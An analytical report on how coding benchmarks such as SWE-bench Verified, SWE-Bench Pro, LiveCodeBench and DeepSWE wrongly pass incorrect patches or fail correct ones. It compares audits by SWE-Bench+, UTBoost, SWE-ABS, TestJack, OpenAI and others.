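# the developer's fix
subprocess_env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)

# a patch from an AI system
env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd
```

The test supplies the password `'secret'` and checks that the same text arrives in the variable. Since `'secret'` is already text, code passes whether or not it converts the password to text. Without the conversion, the code crashes if someone's settings contain the password as the number 12345. Yu and colleagues found 25 patches that passed the test without converting the password, including one from the system that then led the leaderboard.

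Measuring coverage would not have revealed the gap, because the test does run the line with the conversion. The *SWE-ABS* paper accordingly calls the case a "semantic blind spot". (Conference slides by Yu and colleagues list it under "coverage gaps", which they define as code that the tests miss entirely, but that label doesn't fit.)

One could dispute whether the 25 patches are wrong. The issue, at least as the paper summarises it, does not mention non-text passwords. That requirement comes from the reference solution, so an auditor who goes strictly by the written task might pass the patches. Still, a numeric password is an easy mistake in a settings file, and crashing on one looks more like a bug than a design choice.

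### Contest problems and the AlphaCode figures

Contest sites have large, carefully built test suites but often keep them private, so researchers grading programs on contest problems have to find or generate other tests.

The best-known early measurements come from work on AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for solving programming contest problems. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) reported that in existing datasets, 30% to 60% of the programs that passed all the tests were wrong. The rate for its own dataset, CodeContests, was initially 62% and fell to 4% after the researchers generated additional tests and filtered the problems. These figures exclude "slow positives", programs that give correct answers but take too long.

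These are false discovery rates, which run higher for weak systems. AlphaCode was weak by current standards, as its best model solved 34.2% of the held-out problems. It could also submit up to ten programs per problem and needed only one to pass, which gave wrong programs more chances to pass. With a stronger system and a single attempt, a much smaller share of passes on the same tests would probably have been wrong.

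The 4% also does not reflect errors in the added tests. *CodeContests+* (2025), a later project that aimed to improve the dataset, found many incorrect test cases in it, which made programs crash or produce meaningless output. Randomly altering existing inputs can easily create such cases. For example, if a problem specifies that all the numbers in a list are different, but an altered input repeats one, a correct program may fail. EvalPlus avoided some of this by discarding invalid inputs, but contest problems often have more complicated constraints than HumanEval functions.

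To measure false positives and false negatives, *CodeContests+* ran its tests on 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions for each problem. Incomplete tests remained a problem. *CodeHacker* compared the original tests' verdicts with the known status of submissions in the CodeContests+ data and found about 6,000 disagreements. *OJBench* (2025), another contest benchmark, reports that every model it examined scored lower as the number of tests grew, including strong models at the time such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

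### LiveCodeBench and debugging tasks

LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, relies heavily on randomly generated inputs. Ma and colleagues compared its tests with a strengthened set on 101 problems from the contest site AtCoder, using wrong programs people had submitted. LiveCodeBench's tests caught 78.85% of these programs, compared with 93.44% for the strengthened set. LiveCodeBench's tests caught every known wrong program for only about a fifth of the problems.

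*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) cites this work for a false positive rate of 6.5% on LiveCodeBench, in a sample of 101 examples. That figure appears to describe the strengthened tests, which catch 93.44% of wrong programs and miss about 6.5%. LiveCodeBench's own tests miss about 21%. Even the 21% figure may not apply to AI systems, because people wrote the programs. Ma's team found that models tend to make similar mistakes, while human mistakes are more varied and harder for generated tests to catch.

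The 6.5% and 21% figures are shares of wrong code, not of code that passed. To check how much passing code was wrong, Ma's team submitted model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests to LeetCode, a programming site with its own hidden tests. There, 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard problems failed.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark*, which tests whether models can repair bugs planted in working programs, used LeetCode in the same way and found far fewer errors. The researchers submitted 216 patches for LiveCodeBench problems that had passed the tests but differed from the reference solution. LeetCode rejected 4 of them (1.85%). The sample is small, but a simple calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 4.7%, well below 20%. In a separate check, programmers with more than five years of Python experience examined 100 passing patches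 and found no errors.

The paper's proposed explanation is that debugging starts from a program that is nearly correct. A model that changes one line has fewer opportunities to introduce a mistake than one that writes the whole program, so even weak tests may be good enough. If this is right, patches that rewrite more of the program should be wrong more often. The paper measures this with *edit precision*, roughly the share of a model's edits that the repair needed. The four rejected patches had an average precision of 0.25, compared with 0.45 for the accepted ones. This fits the explanation, but four patches are too few to establish it.

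Another reason is that the researchers kept a planted bug in the benchmark only if the existing tests failed on the program that contained it. A patch that leaves the program unchanged therefore can't pass, and neither can most patches that miss the bug. The tests for a GitHub issue provide a weaker guarantee, because they detect the failure the developer had in mind but may miss closely related ones, such as `kernS` crashing on a similar expression. None of the 216 patches came from the benchmark's repository tasks, so the 1.85% should not be applied to those tasks.

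### SWE-Bench+ and leaked answers

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, October 2024) gave the first prominent warning about incomplete tests in whole-repository benchmarks, a year after SWE-bench appeared. It examined passing patches from SWE-agent with GPT-4, then one of the leading systems. The published results listed 286 of the 2,294 tasks as resolved, and the researchers confirmed from the logs that all tests had passed for 251 of these. Three of the researchers independently compared each of the 251 patches with the reference solution, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

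"SWE-Bench+: Enhanced Coding Benchmark for LLMs" examines 251 patches by SWE-agent with GPT-4 that passed SWE-bench's tests, and attributes 78 of the passes (31.08%) to weak tests. Of these 78 patches, 32 were incorrect, 37 were incomplete, and 9 changed different files or functions from the reference solution. For another 82 (32.67%), the answer was in the issue or the comments below it. The paper judged the remaining 91 patches correct, and counting only those lowers the success rate from 12.47% to 3.97%.

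The fall to 3.97% has often served as evidence of weak tests, but they account for less than half of it:

| | Tasks | Share of all 2,294 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Listed as resolved | 286 | 12.47% |
| Removed because the logs did not confirm a pass | 35 | 1.53% |
| Removed because of a leaked answer | 82 | 3.57% |
| Removed because of weak tests | 78 | 3.40% |
| Remaining | 91 | 3.97% |

Removing only the 78 passes that the researchers blamed on weak tests would have left a success rate of about 9.1%. (The paper also gives a corrected rate of 5.49%, which matches the result if the 35 unconfirmed passes stay in.)

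A leaked answer is a different problem from a false positive. In one SymPy task, the issue contained the exact code that fixed it. A system that copies this code produces a correct patch, and the grader is right to pass it. But the pass is poor evidence that the system could have found the fix alone, so leaks matter a great deal for measuring ability. The count of 82 may also be too high, because it includes answers that appeared only in the comments. The researchers write that models receive the comments as input, but in SWE-bench's standard set-up they receive only the issue.

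The count of 78 is also uncertain because it is based mainly on comparing patches with the reference solution, and a correct patch can differ from the reference. In a Matplotlib task, for example, the model edited a different file than the developer did. This is suspicious, but programmers can often fix a bug in more than one place.

One of Aleithan and colleagues' examples of an incorrect patch looks doubtful. A Django task asked for a way to go through an ordered set in reverse. They say the developer's fix reverses the underlying dictionary, while the model's patch reverses only the dictionary's keys and so gives a different result. But reversing a dictionary in Python also goes through its keys, and Django's ordered set stores its items as keys, so the two patches as described should return the same items in the same order. Running both on a few inputs would have shown whether they differ.

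The researchers also looked at SWE-bench Verified, where human reviewers had rated whether the tests were too strict but not whether they were too weak. SWE-agent's patches passed the tests for 112 of the 500 tasks, and the researchers judged 25 of those patches (22%) incorrect or incomplete.

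## Finding false positives with new tests

The obvious remedy for incomplete tests is to add more. If the old tests stay in place, this cannot add false positives, but it also cannot remove false negatives and may create new ones.

Programming contests are useful for measuring both effects because they have many submissions already labelled right or wrong. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues wanted to train models to write faster programs, but found that the tests in CodeContests, the dataset behind AlphaCode, accepted too much wrong code (*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, 2026). They had a language model write small programs that generate new inputs for each problem. They ran people's correct submissions to get the expected outputs, and kept a set of inputs only if at least two submissions agreed on every answer. On a sample of 257 problems, the average share of wrong submissions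 that passed fell from 8.27% to 2.11%. The average share of correct submissions that passed also fell, from 99.99% to 89.98%.

The ten-point loss was larger than the six-point gain, but part of the loss came from wrong submissions that had been labelled correct because they passed the original tests, which were weak. For one problem, the new tests caught 26 wrong submissions and also rejected three labelled correct that had bugs. Other losses came from problems with the new tests. For another problem, only 12% of the correct submissions still passed, mainly because the new inputs were so large that the programs ran out of time. For a third, one of the new inputs broke the rules in the problem statement, and about half of the correct submissions failed. Chambon and colleagues then removed tests that failed too many correct submissions, and dropped any problem that still lost more than a quarter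 of them.

On two problems, the share of correct submissions that passed went up. This would be impossible if every program got the same result each time it ran, but some ran close to the time limit and happened to finish in time on the second run.

Tasks built from GitHub issues are harder to strengthen in this way, because most of them come with only one solution known to be correct, the reference solution. Running new tests on it will catch those that expect a plainly wrong answer, but not those that only the reference solution can pass.

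### Strengthening the tests in advance

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) made the first automated attempt to find false positives in SWE-bench with new tests. The tool gives GPT-4o the issue, the existing tests and a list of the project's files. The model picks three files where new tests might belong, narrows these down to specific functions and then lines, and writes tests there, 61 times per task with varying randomness. The tool runs the new tests on the reference solution and on every submitted patch that had passed the old tests. If a patch behaves differently from the reference solution, two of the researchers read the patch and the tests and decide whether the old tests were inadequate.

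One of the flagged tasks comes from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. The task is to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in its two inputs, `x` and `y`. The developer's test has missing values in both. A patch from an IBM system removes the missing values from each input separately and raises an error if the results differ in length. It passes the developer's test but fails UTBoost's test, in which only `x` has missing values.

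UTBoost found 36 tasks with inadequate tests, 23 of them in SWE-bench Lite (a 300-task subset) and 26 in SWE-bench Verified, with some in both. Yu and colleagues counted 345 wrongly passed patches, including those they caught by repairing the harness's log parser. The new tests alone caught 170 patches in Lite and 92 in Verified, or 28% and 16% of the passing patches for the affected tasks. After all the corrections, 18 of 44 systems changed rank on Lite and 11 of 45 on Verified. The top two systems on Verified, from Amazon and devlo, lost seven and three passes, which lowered their scores from 55.0% and 54.2% to a tie at 53.6%.

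SWE-ABS, a later tool by a team with the same lead author, works harder at finding mistakes that the tests would miss. It uses GPT-5 and goes through these steps:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference solution and the developer's tests, and writes more tests.
2. It looks for tests that depend on details of the reference solution, such as the wording of an error message, and loosens them.
3. A program-analysis tool finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them. GPT-5 writes tests for any of these lines that no test runs.
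4. GPT-5 writes *mutants*, altered versions of the reference solution that still pass the original tests. Three language models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves the same as the reference solution.
5. If a mutant behaves differently but passes the new tests, GPT-5 writes a test to catch it. If a mutant behaves the same but fails, GPT-5 loosens the test that failed it.

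The last two steps are a way of practising on wrong patches before any real ones arrive. (STING, another tool, also uses altered reference solutions to find gaps in a test suite.)

Yu and colleagues applied the strengthened tests to 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 systems on SWE-bench Verified. The tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The leading system's success rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. Of the 500 tasks, 251 had at least one rejected patch.

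Most of this drop came from the first and simplest step: the tests GPT-5 wrote before any refinements lowered the average score by 10.3 percentage points. Adding the coverage step increased the drop to 11.3 points, and adding the mutants increased it to 14.6. As with HumanEval, aiming tests at particular mistakes helped more than extending coverage.

Yu and colleagues say SWE-ABS strengthened 25 times as many tasks as UTBoost, 251 against 10. But UTBoost's paper reported 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The 10 are the tasks on which UTBoost's tests rejected a patch from one of the 30 newer systems, which apparently avoid some of the mistakes that older ones made. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the 11,041 patches, about 1%. A fixed set of extra tests seems to become somewhat less useful as systems change.

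Yu and colleagues also tried 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and, according to their conference slides, strengthened 64.7% of them, compared with 50.2% for Verified. They conclude that a harder benchmark does not necessarily have better tests. That is probably true, but the comparison isn't quite fair because they drew the 150 tasks only from those that at least one system had passed. The 500 Verified tasks may include some that no system passed, and a task without a passing patch can't count as strengthened.

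### Examining each submission

Tests written in advance can catch only the mistakes their author, human or machine, thought of. The alternative is to take each passing patch and search for an input on which it behaves incorrectly.

PatchDiff, from Wang, Pradel and Liu's *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2026), looks for false positives by running the patch and the reference solution and comparing their behaviour. A difference is not necessarily an error. Yao and colleagues report that people who reviewed divergent patches could confirm only 28.6% of them as incorrect, and could not judge most of them either way.

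A DeepSWE task to add alerts to Updo, a monitoring tool, shows why. A target that has gone down counts as recovered after a set number of successful checks in a row, and the alert includes a counter of those checks. When the second of two required checks succeeds, the reference solution resets the counter and reports 0. All seven passing patches that Yao's team examined report 2. The task's text doesn't specify when to reset the counter, and both answers make sense.

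TestJack, which Yao and colleagues published in October 2026, is an attempt to keep the differences that matter and discard the rest. They describe each task with three sets of behaviour:

- B(T₀) is the behaviour that the benchmark's tests check.
- B(P) is the behaviour that the task's text requires, either explicitly or by implication.
- B(G) is the behaviour of the reference solution.

They assume that these sets are nested:

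B(T₀) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G)

Passing the tests shows that a patch is correct only on B(T₀), the smallest set. Any errors lie between B(T₀) and B(P), where the text requires something that no test checks. The behavior between B(P) and B(G) reflects choices the developer happened to make, and a correct patch can differ there.

A valid counterexample is then a test of something in B(P) that the reference solution passes and the patch fails. If the test could check anything in B(G), as in PatchDiff, a patch could fail for resetting a counter at a different moment than the reference solution does. If the reference solution did not have to pass, the test's correctness would depend entirely on a language model working out the right answer from the text, which it might get wrong.

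The nesting may not hold. If the benchmark's tests check something that the text does not require, correct patches fail, and TestJack does not detect this because it examines only patches that pass. If the reference solution lacks something that the text requires, a valid test for that requirement fails on the reference solution, so TestJack discards the test and misses the error.

An AI agent running GPT-5.5 builds three copies of the project: one with the patch, one with the reference solution and one with neither. It breaks the text into a checklist of requirements and looks for code in the patch that the benchmark's tests never run or that seems to exist only to satisfy them. For each suspected error, it writes a test and runs it on the copies. The second agent checks these tests against the text, but may not use the reference solution to decide what the text requires. If the patch fails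 even one approved test, the patch is refuted.

Readers can disagree about which requirements a text implies, so Yao and colleagues use the models' behavior to decide. If most of a model's passing patches fail the new test for a requirement, they count that model as having "skipped" it. If more than half of the models skip a requirement that the text does not state, they call the text ambiguous and do not count the failure against the patch. They acknowledge that this rule can miss real errors, since models may all overlook the same obvious requirement, or notice it and not bother to meet it.

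A SWE-Bench Pro task for Navidrome, a music server, gives a clear example of a false positive. The task is to track each album's image files, and its description explicitly asks for a new database column to store their locations. The benchmark runs a single test, which checks that a scan of the music folder finds a file called `cover.jpg`. GPT-5.6 Sol's patch passed this test because it finds the file, but it never creates the column, so the server has nowhere to store the location. Navidrome's own tests, which the benchmark doesn't run, fail on this patch with an error about the missing column.

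A second case is more ambiguous. The task was to stop Open Library, an online book catalogue, from losing users' notes when it merged two records, and to report how many notes it had failed to move. The benchmark's test contains only one conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol's patch always reports one failure, however many conflicts there are, and abandons the whole merge, including notes that it could have moved. The task text describes a conflict as "one failure", which one could perhaps read as permission to always report one. Yao and colleagues base their verdict mainly on the other errors, and make no claim about what the model intended.

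These are the results of the full audit:

| Benchmark | Trials | Passes | Passes refuted | Share of passes refuted | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 85 | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
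| SWE-Marathon | 79 | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| Total | 8,862 | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% |

(SkillsBench tests whether written instructions help agents with varied tasks, and SWE-Marathon consists of very long programming projects. The audit used only 13 tasks from the first and two from the second.)

The overall figure of 34.4% mostly reflects DeepSWE, which accounted for 80% of the refutations. On the other four benchmarks combined, TestJack refuted 18.6% of passes.

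The order of the benchmarks is surprising, because DeepSWE's makers wrote their tests by hand to avoid the weaknesses of tests from pull requests. Yao and colleagues take this as evidence that careful test design does not solve the problem. But the table is a poor guide to the quality of the tests, partly because the trials came from different models. GPT-5.6 Sol made all the attempts at SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, while a mixture of stronger and weaker systems made the DeepSWE attempts, and weaker systems tend to have more bad passes on the same tests. The length of the task's text probably matters too. TestJack can refute a patch only for violating something that the text requires, and a short GitHub issue requires much less than a detailed specification, so a low rate on SWE-bench Verified may partly reflect how little its issues require.

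SWE-ABS rejected 19.8% of passes on SWE-bench Verified, more than twice TestJack's 7.6%. Both the systems and the standard for rejecting a patch were different. SWE-ABS derives the expected behavior from the reference solution, so it can reject a patch over a detail that isn't in the issue, such as the numeric password in the Django example.

### Errors in the new tests

A language model that writes tests has to supply the expected results. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) measured how often those results are wrong. Models wrote small Python functions from short descriptions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests for them. In one condition, Sonnet received only the short description, with an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases. In the other, it also received a full list of rules for the function. A separate set of hand-written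 tests determined which functions were correct.

Tests based on the short description wrongly failed 33% of the correct functions, while tests based on the rules wrongly failed none and caught more bugs. The content of the rules mattered more than their layout. With the same rules written as a plain paragraph, the model still caught 27 of 30 bugs, compared with 2 of 30 when it planned its tests without the rules. This supports TestJack's decision to start from the text, at least where the text is detailed, but most GitHub issues are closer to the short description.

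SWE-ABS and TestJack run their new tests on the reference solution, which should remove many of these wrong guesses. But any mistake in the reference solution then counts as correct. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted faults in 145 merged pull requests from three Python projects, choosing faults that the projects' own tests missed. They then had a model write tests for the changed code with the faults in place. Between 8% and 17% of the tests, depending on the project, passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the reverse and exposed the fault.

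Those rates apply to code known to contain a fault. Most reference solutions presumably have none, but some in HumanEval were defective.

Even a correct reference solution contains arbitrary choices, and some of the new tests still depended on them after SWE-ABS's step for loosening tests. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 with new tests tied to the reference solution. They call this a false negative rate of 10.6%, but it is the share of tasks affected, not the share of correct patches rejected. They corrected these tests before calculating the headline results.

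Even after correction, the tests for 45 of the 53 tasks reject at least one passing patch, compared with 206 of the other 447. The 53 tasks are about a tenth of the benchmark but account for 23% of the rejected patches. The researchers may have been more likely to notice a problem in tasks where many patches failed, or some of the corrected tests may still be too strict. Ignoring the rejections on these tasks leaves 1,683 rejected patches and lowers the share of passing patches rejected from 19.8% to 15.2%.

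Two of the researchers also examined 100 rejected patches and sorted them by type of error. They attributed 47% to faulty logic and 35% to incomplete fixes, though the later slides give 46% and 29%. The categories help explain what goes wrong, but none is for correct patches, so the analysis can't be used to estimate how many patches were wrongly rejected.

### How consistent TestJack is

The published costs imply that a full TestJack audit costs roughly $9 per patch on the three benchmarks where Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper variant. The variant first writes tests for requirements that the benchmark's tests seem to miss. It then audits a randomly chosen passing patch in full and runs any counterexample it finds on all the other passing patches for the same task. It does this up to three times per task.

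A test that checks a real requirement should apply to everyone's code, so it makes sense for the cheaper variant of TestJack to share counterexamples. Sharing cut the cost by 85%, but the variant often disagreed with the full audit. On the same 2,931 passes, the full audit refuted 1,265 and the cheaper variant refuted 1,863. Both refuted about 916 of the same passes, which is 72% of the full audit's refutations but only 49% of the cheaper variant's.

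That 49% is only a little better than chance. The full audit refuted 43% of all these passes, so a method that picked passes at random would have agreed with it 43% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is about 0.15. SWE-ABS also did only a little better than chance on these benchmarks, where the full audit confirmed 50.4% of its rejections.

Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to ambiguous task texts. By their rule for implied requirements, 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks have at least one ambiguous requirement. A test that accepts only the interpretation used in the reference solution can fail every patch for a task. In one such task, all 30 patches failed because they were based on a different interpretation of a poorly defined flag.

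The cheaper variant refuted about 947 patches that the full audit had cleared, which casts doubt on the 34.4%. If the variant's tests were valid, the full audit missed hundreds of real errors and its figures are too low. If many were invalid, the second agent approved bad tests. The same agent decided which refutations counted in the full audit, so some of those may be wrong too. A bad test in the full audit affects only one patch, which limits the error, but it is not clear by how much.

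Human reviewers could resolve this by checking a random sample of refutations. The TestJack paper discusses several cases in detail but reports no such review. Its appendix on limitations states that the figures for the cheaper variant measure agreement with TestJack's own full audit, not with human labels, and that a language model decides what each text requires. Running the tests proves that a patch and the reference solution behave differently, but deciding whether the difference matters still requires judgement.

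The cookie example in the paper shows how fine that judgement can be. A DeepSWE task asks for a new way to store cookies in httpx, a Python library for making web requests. Under the task description, cookies marked "Secure" may be sent only over HTTPS. A patch from Claude Opus 4.8 also sends them over the WebSocket protocol `wss`. TestJack counts this as an error, which is correct if the description is read literally. But `wss` is encrypted too, and Python's standard cookie library treats it as secure by default, so a maintainer might well have accepted the patch.

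Other refutations for the same task are hard to dispute. The task text requires the new cookie store to work wherever httpx accepts cookies, but nine passing patches crash when a user supplies the store with a single request.

### Why two audits of DeepSWE disagree

TestJack refuted 43.5% of DeepSWE's passes, whereas Datacurve, which made the benchmark, reported only 0.3% false positives. Datacurve's figure appears to be a share of all trials rather than of passes, which would explain part of the gap. If about 46% of its trials passed, as in TestJack's data, 0.3% of trials is about 0.7% of passes.

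| Method | Share of DeepSWE passes judged wrong |
|---|---|
| Datacurve's language-model judge | about 0.7% (converted) |
| SWE-ABS's added tests | 8.6% |
| TestJack, full audit | 43.5% |
| TestJack, cheaper variant | 64.0% |

With the same denominator, the two audits still differ by a factor of more than 60, probably mainly because they counted different things as wrong. Datacurve also used a smaller sample of 30 tasks and different trials, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

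Datacurve's judge assessed whether a patch solved the problem, while TestJack's agent searched for any requirement that the patch violated. According to the agent's instructions, a task typically has 15 to 60 requirements. Suppose a task has 30, and a patch meets each one with a probability of 98%, independently of the others. The patch then has a 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%, chance of violating at least one. A judge reading a patch that meets nearly every requirement could easily miss a violation, but an agent that writes and runs tests for each requirement has a good chance of finding it.

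Datacurve's figure of 0.3% almost certainly underestimates how often a passing patch contains an error. The nine httpx patches that crash make up 0.14% of all the trials in TestJack's data, so two defects of that size would account for nearly all of the 0.3%. TestJack's figure is harder to assess. It may be roughly right for someone who needs every stated requirement met, but it depends on a language model's reading of the text, and a user who only needs the main feature to work would accept many of the patches TestJack refutes.

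The results also cast doubt on Datacurve's claim that DeepSWE has far fewer false positives than SWE-Bench Pro, since TestJack refuted a larger share of passes on DeepSWE. Datacurve reported a larger difference in false negatives, but the results provide no evidence about that difference because TestJack examined only patches that had passed.

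## Tests that demand what the task never stated

Correct code can also fail, often because a test requires something the task never mentioned.

Keeping the tests hidden is fair in itself, since a system that could read them could store the expected answers. In *RELIC*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish hidden tests from hidden requirements. If a task says that a program must read any valid JSON file, the grader can fairly test it with a JSON file that the system has never seen. If the task asks for JSON and CSV, and the grader also tests YAML, a third data format, the grader has added a requirement. Du and colleagues found this case in CooperBench, a benchmark in which two agents add features to the same project. In Yao and colleagues' notation for TestJack, a hidden requirement is behaviour that is in B(T₀), because the tests check it, but not in B(P), because the task text doesn't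 call for it.

### Names, wording and extra features

Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, includes a program that draws diagrams of classes. In the SWE-bench task pylint-4551, a user asks for these diagrams to show the types that programmers declare in their code. The developer's fix put part of this work in a new function called `get_annotation`, and one of the test files imports it by name:

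```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue never mentions `get_annotation`. If a patch does the same work in a function with another name, Python stops at this line with an import error and runs none of the tests in the file, so the patch fails even if its diagrams are correct.

In a similar case from SWE-Bench Pro, the tests call a private helper function named `parseRpmQfLine`. Other parts of a program aren't supposed to rely on private helpers, so developers normally feel free to rename, merge or delete them. A test that calls one therefore checks how the developer organised the code.

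In sympy-18199, the tests cover more work than the task describes. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder after division by p. The task's text comes from a single issue, which is that the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p. The developer's pull request fixed this and two other issues, and also extended the function to values of p that aren't prime. The tests check all three fixes. According to OpenAI, models often implement the described fix correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

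The unstated detail can be as small as a file extension. One SWE-Bench Pro task for the vulnerability scanner vuls requires a list of the applications installed on a Mac. The instructions require using the folder's name when an application's name can't be read. Two agent configurations did this and reported `Sample.app`, but the test expects `Sample` because the developer's code removes the extension. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that no configuration they tried had solved the original task, and that all five solved it once the instructions mentioned the extension.

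### What a competent developer could infer

No task description states everything. If a user reports that a function crashes on one expression, a competent developer will make sure it also works on similar ones, so a test of a similar expression is fair. Developers also read the surrounding code. If every other function in a file raises a `ValueError` for bad input, a new function probably should too.

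Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, turn this into a question. Imagine competent developers who work in the repository and have read the task, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. Each of them writes a correct fix. Would every one of those fixes pass? The answer is a score from 1 to 4:

| Score | What the tests require | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Behaviour that the task describes almost word for word | The issue says that clearing a queue leaves items behind, and the test checks that the queue is empty. |
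| 2 | Details that a careful reader would infer | The issue says that 2.5 rounds to the wrong number, and the test also tries −2.5. |
| 3 | One of several valid results | The issue asks for a clear error, and the test requires one exact message. |
| 4 | A detail of how the developer wrote the fix | The issue is about saving a user, and the test calls a private function instead. |

Scores of 3 and 4 count as overspecified, which this report calls overly strict. The standard is demanding because one reasonable fix that fails is enough for a 3, even if nearly every developer would have written a different fix.

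The surrounding code can also suggest a different behavior from the one the test requires. In django-16667, a form for entering dates crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The issue reports the crash but doesn't specify what the form should return instead. For other invalid dates, the form already returns the values the user submitted, so a sensible developer might do the same here, but the test requires the exact text `0-0-0`.

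Auditors draw the line between scores 2 and 3 in different places. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for Epoch AI, counted a task as flawed because its issue was about negative hours but its tests also covered negative minutes. They said they were deliberately strict to get an upper bound. On Aggarwal and Hu's scale, the task would more likely get a 2, since hours and minutes are closely related inputs.

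Du and colleagues separate *definite defects* from *ambiguities*. A CooperBench task has a definite defect if, for example, it names a parameter `compress` and the tests call it `compression`. An ambiguity arises when the task doesn't say what should happen if someone removes a nonexistent filter, but the tests accept only one answer. Their audit excluded 183 of the benchmark's 652 scored feature pairs. Of those 183, 111 had a definite defect.

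Some tasks that every system fails are fair but hard. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) used models from three families to judge whether each of 4,404 task descriptions gave a competent engineer all the public behaviour needed to pass the hidden tests. All three approved 575 descriptions that no blind attempt had ever satisfied. However, the models could see the hidden tests while judging, so a requirement may have seemed obvious to them even if the description left it out.

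### Screening and re-auditing SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove unfair tasks. It had 93 professional developers review 1,699 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how poorly the issue specified the work and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either question. The ratings flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Including those with other problems, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks. It then picked 500 of the roughly 540 that remained, keeping as many as possible of those that would take a developer more than an hour.

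Using the harshest of three reviewers' ratings for each task discards many good tasks. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of good tasks (a hypothetical figure) and the reviewers err independently, the rule discards about 27% of good tasks. OpenAI accepted this loss to be more confident in the remaining tasks.

In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the 500 tasks were still flawed. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions on the leaderboard had solved, checked 40 of them by hand, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. If the same rate holds for all 85, about 30 tasks are invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. If it also holds for tasks that only one or two of the five submissions had solved, the estimate rises to 10%.

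OpenAI's audit of February 2026 found more flawed tasks, just among the 138 that o3 had not solved consistently. An additional team rechecked every problem that one of the six or more engineers on a task reported. The percentages that OpenAI gives work out as follows:

| Problem | Tasks | Share of the 138 audited | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce details of the implementation (too strict, like pylint-4551) | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
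| Tests check functions the task doesn't describe (too wide, like sympy-18199) | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other problems | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that a good model kept failing, and unfair tests can cause such failures, so the figure doesn't describe the whole benchmark. If the engineers were right, 16.4% is the minimum for the whole benchmark, because the audit left out the other 362 tasks.

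OpenAI also says in its summary that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks have tests that reject correct code. The breakdown supports this for the tasks in the first two rows, which make up 54.3% of those audited. The other seven tasks counted in the 59.4% had miscellaneous problems that may or may not make their tests reject correct code.

The two estimates differ mainly because the auditors judged hard tasks differently. If Brand and Denain's rate of 35% held for OpenAI's 138 tasks, 48 would be flawed, or just under 10% of the benchmark. Their sample of 40 is small, but a simple calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 50%, which excludes OpenAI's 59.4%. OpenAI's rate is probably higher partly because six reviewers checked each task and any of them could raise a problem.

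So many of the original tasks were bad that even careful screening in 2024 would have left some. The reviewers discarded about 1,160 tasks. If most of those discards were justified, and about 82 bad tasks got through, the reviewers missed roughly one bad task in 15. If only half were justified, they missed about one in eight.

### SWE-Bench Pro and Scale AI's revision

After the February audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. Tasks in SWE-Bench Pro list their requirements and describe any new interfaces, which should leave fewer details unstated. On its 731 public tasks, the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

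In July 2026 OpenAI published its audit of those tasks, which judged 200 of them broken according to the agent-assisted review and 249 according to the engineers. The AI agents in the first review could run the tests and search the repository. OpenAI wanted them to separate real gaps from ambiguities that a look at nearby code would settle. The problems fell into four main categories:

- *Overly strict tests* enforce details of the implementation that the task doesn't state.
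- *Underspecified prompts* leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- *Low-coverage tests* check too little, so incomplete fixes can pass.
- *Misleading prompts* point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

In February, OpenAI had called the first category "narrow" tests and the second "wide" tests. It concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

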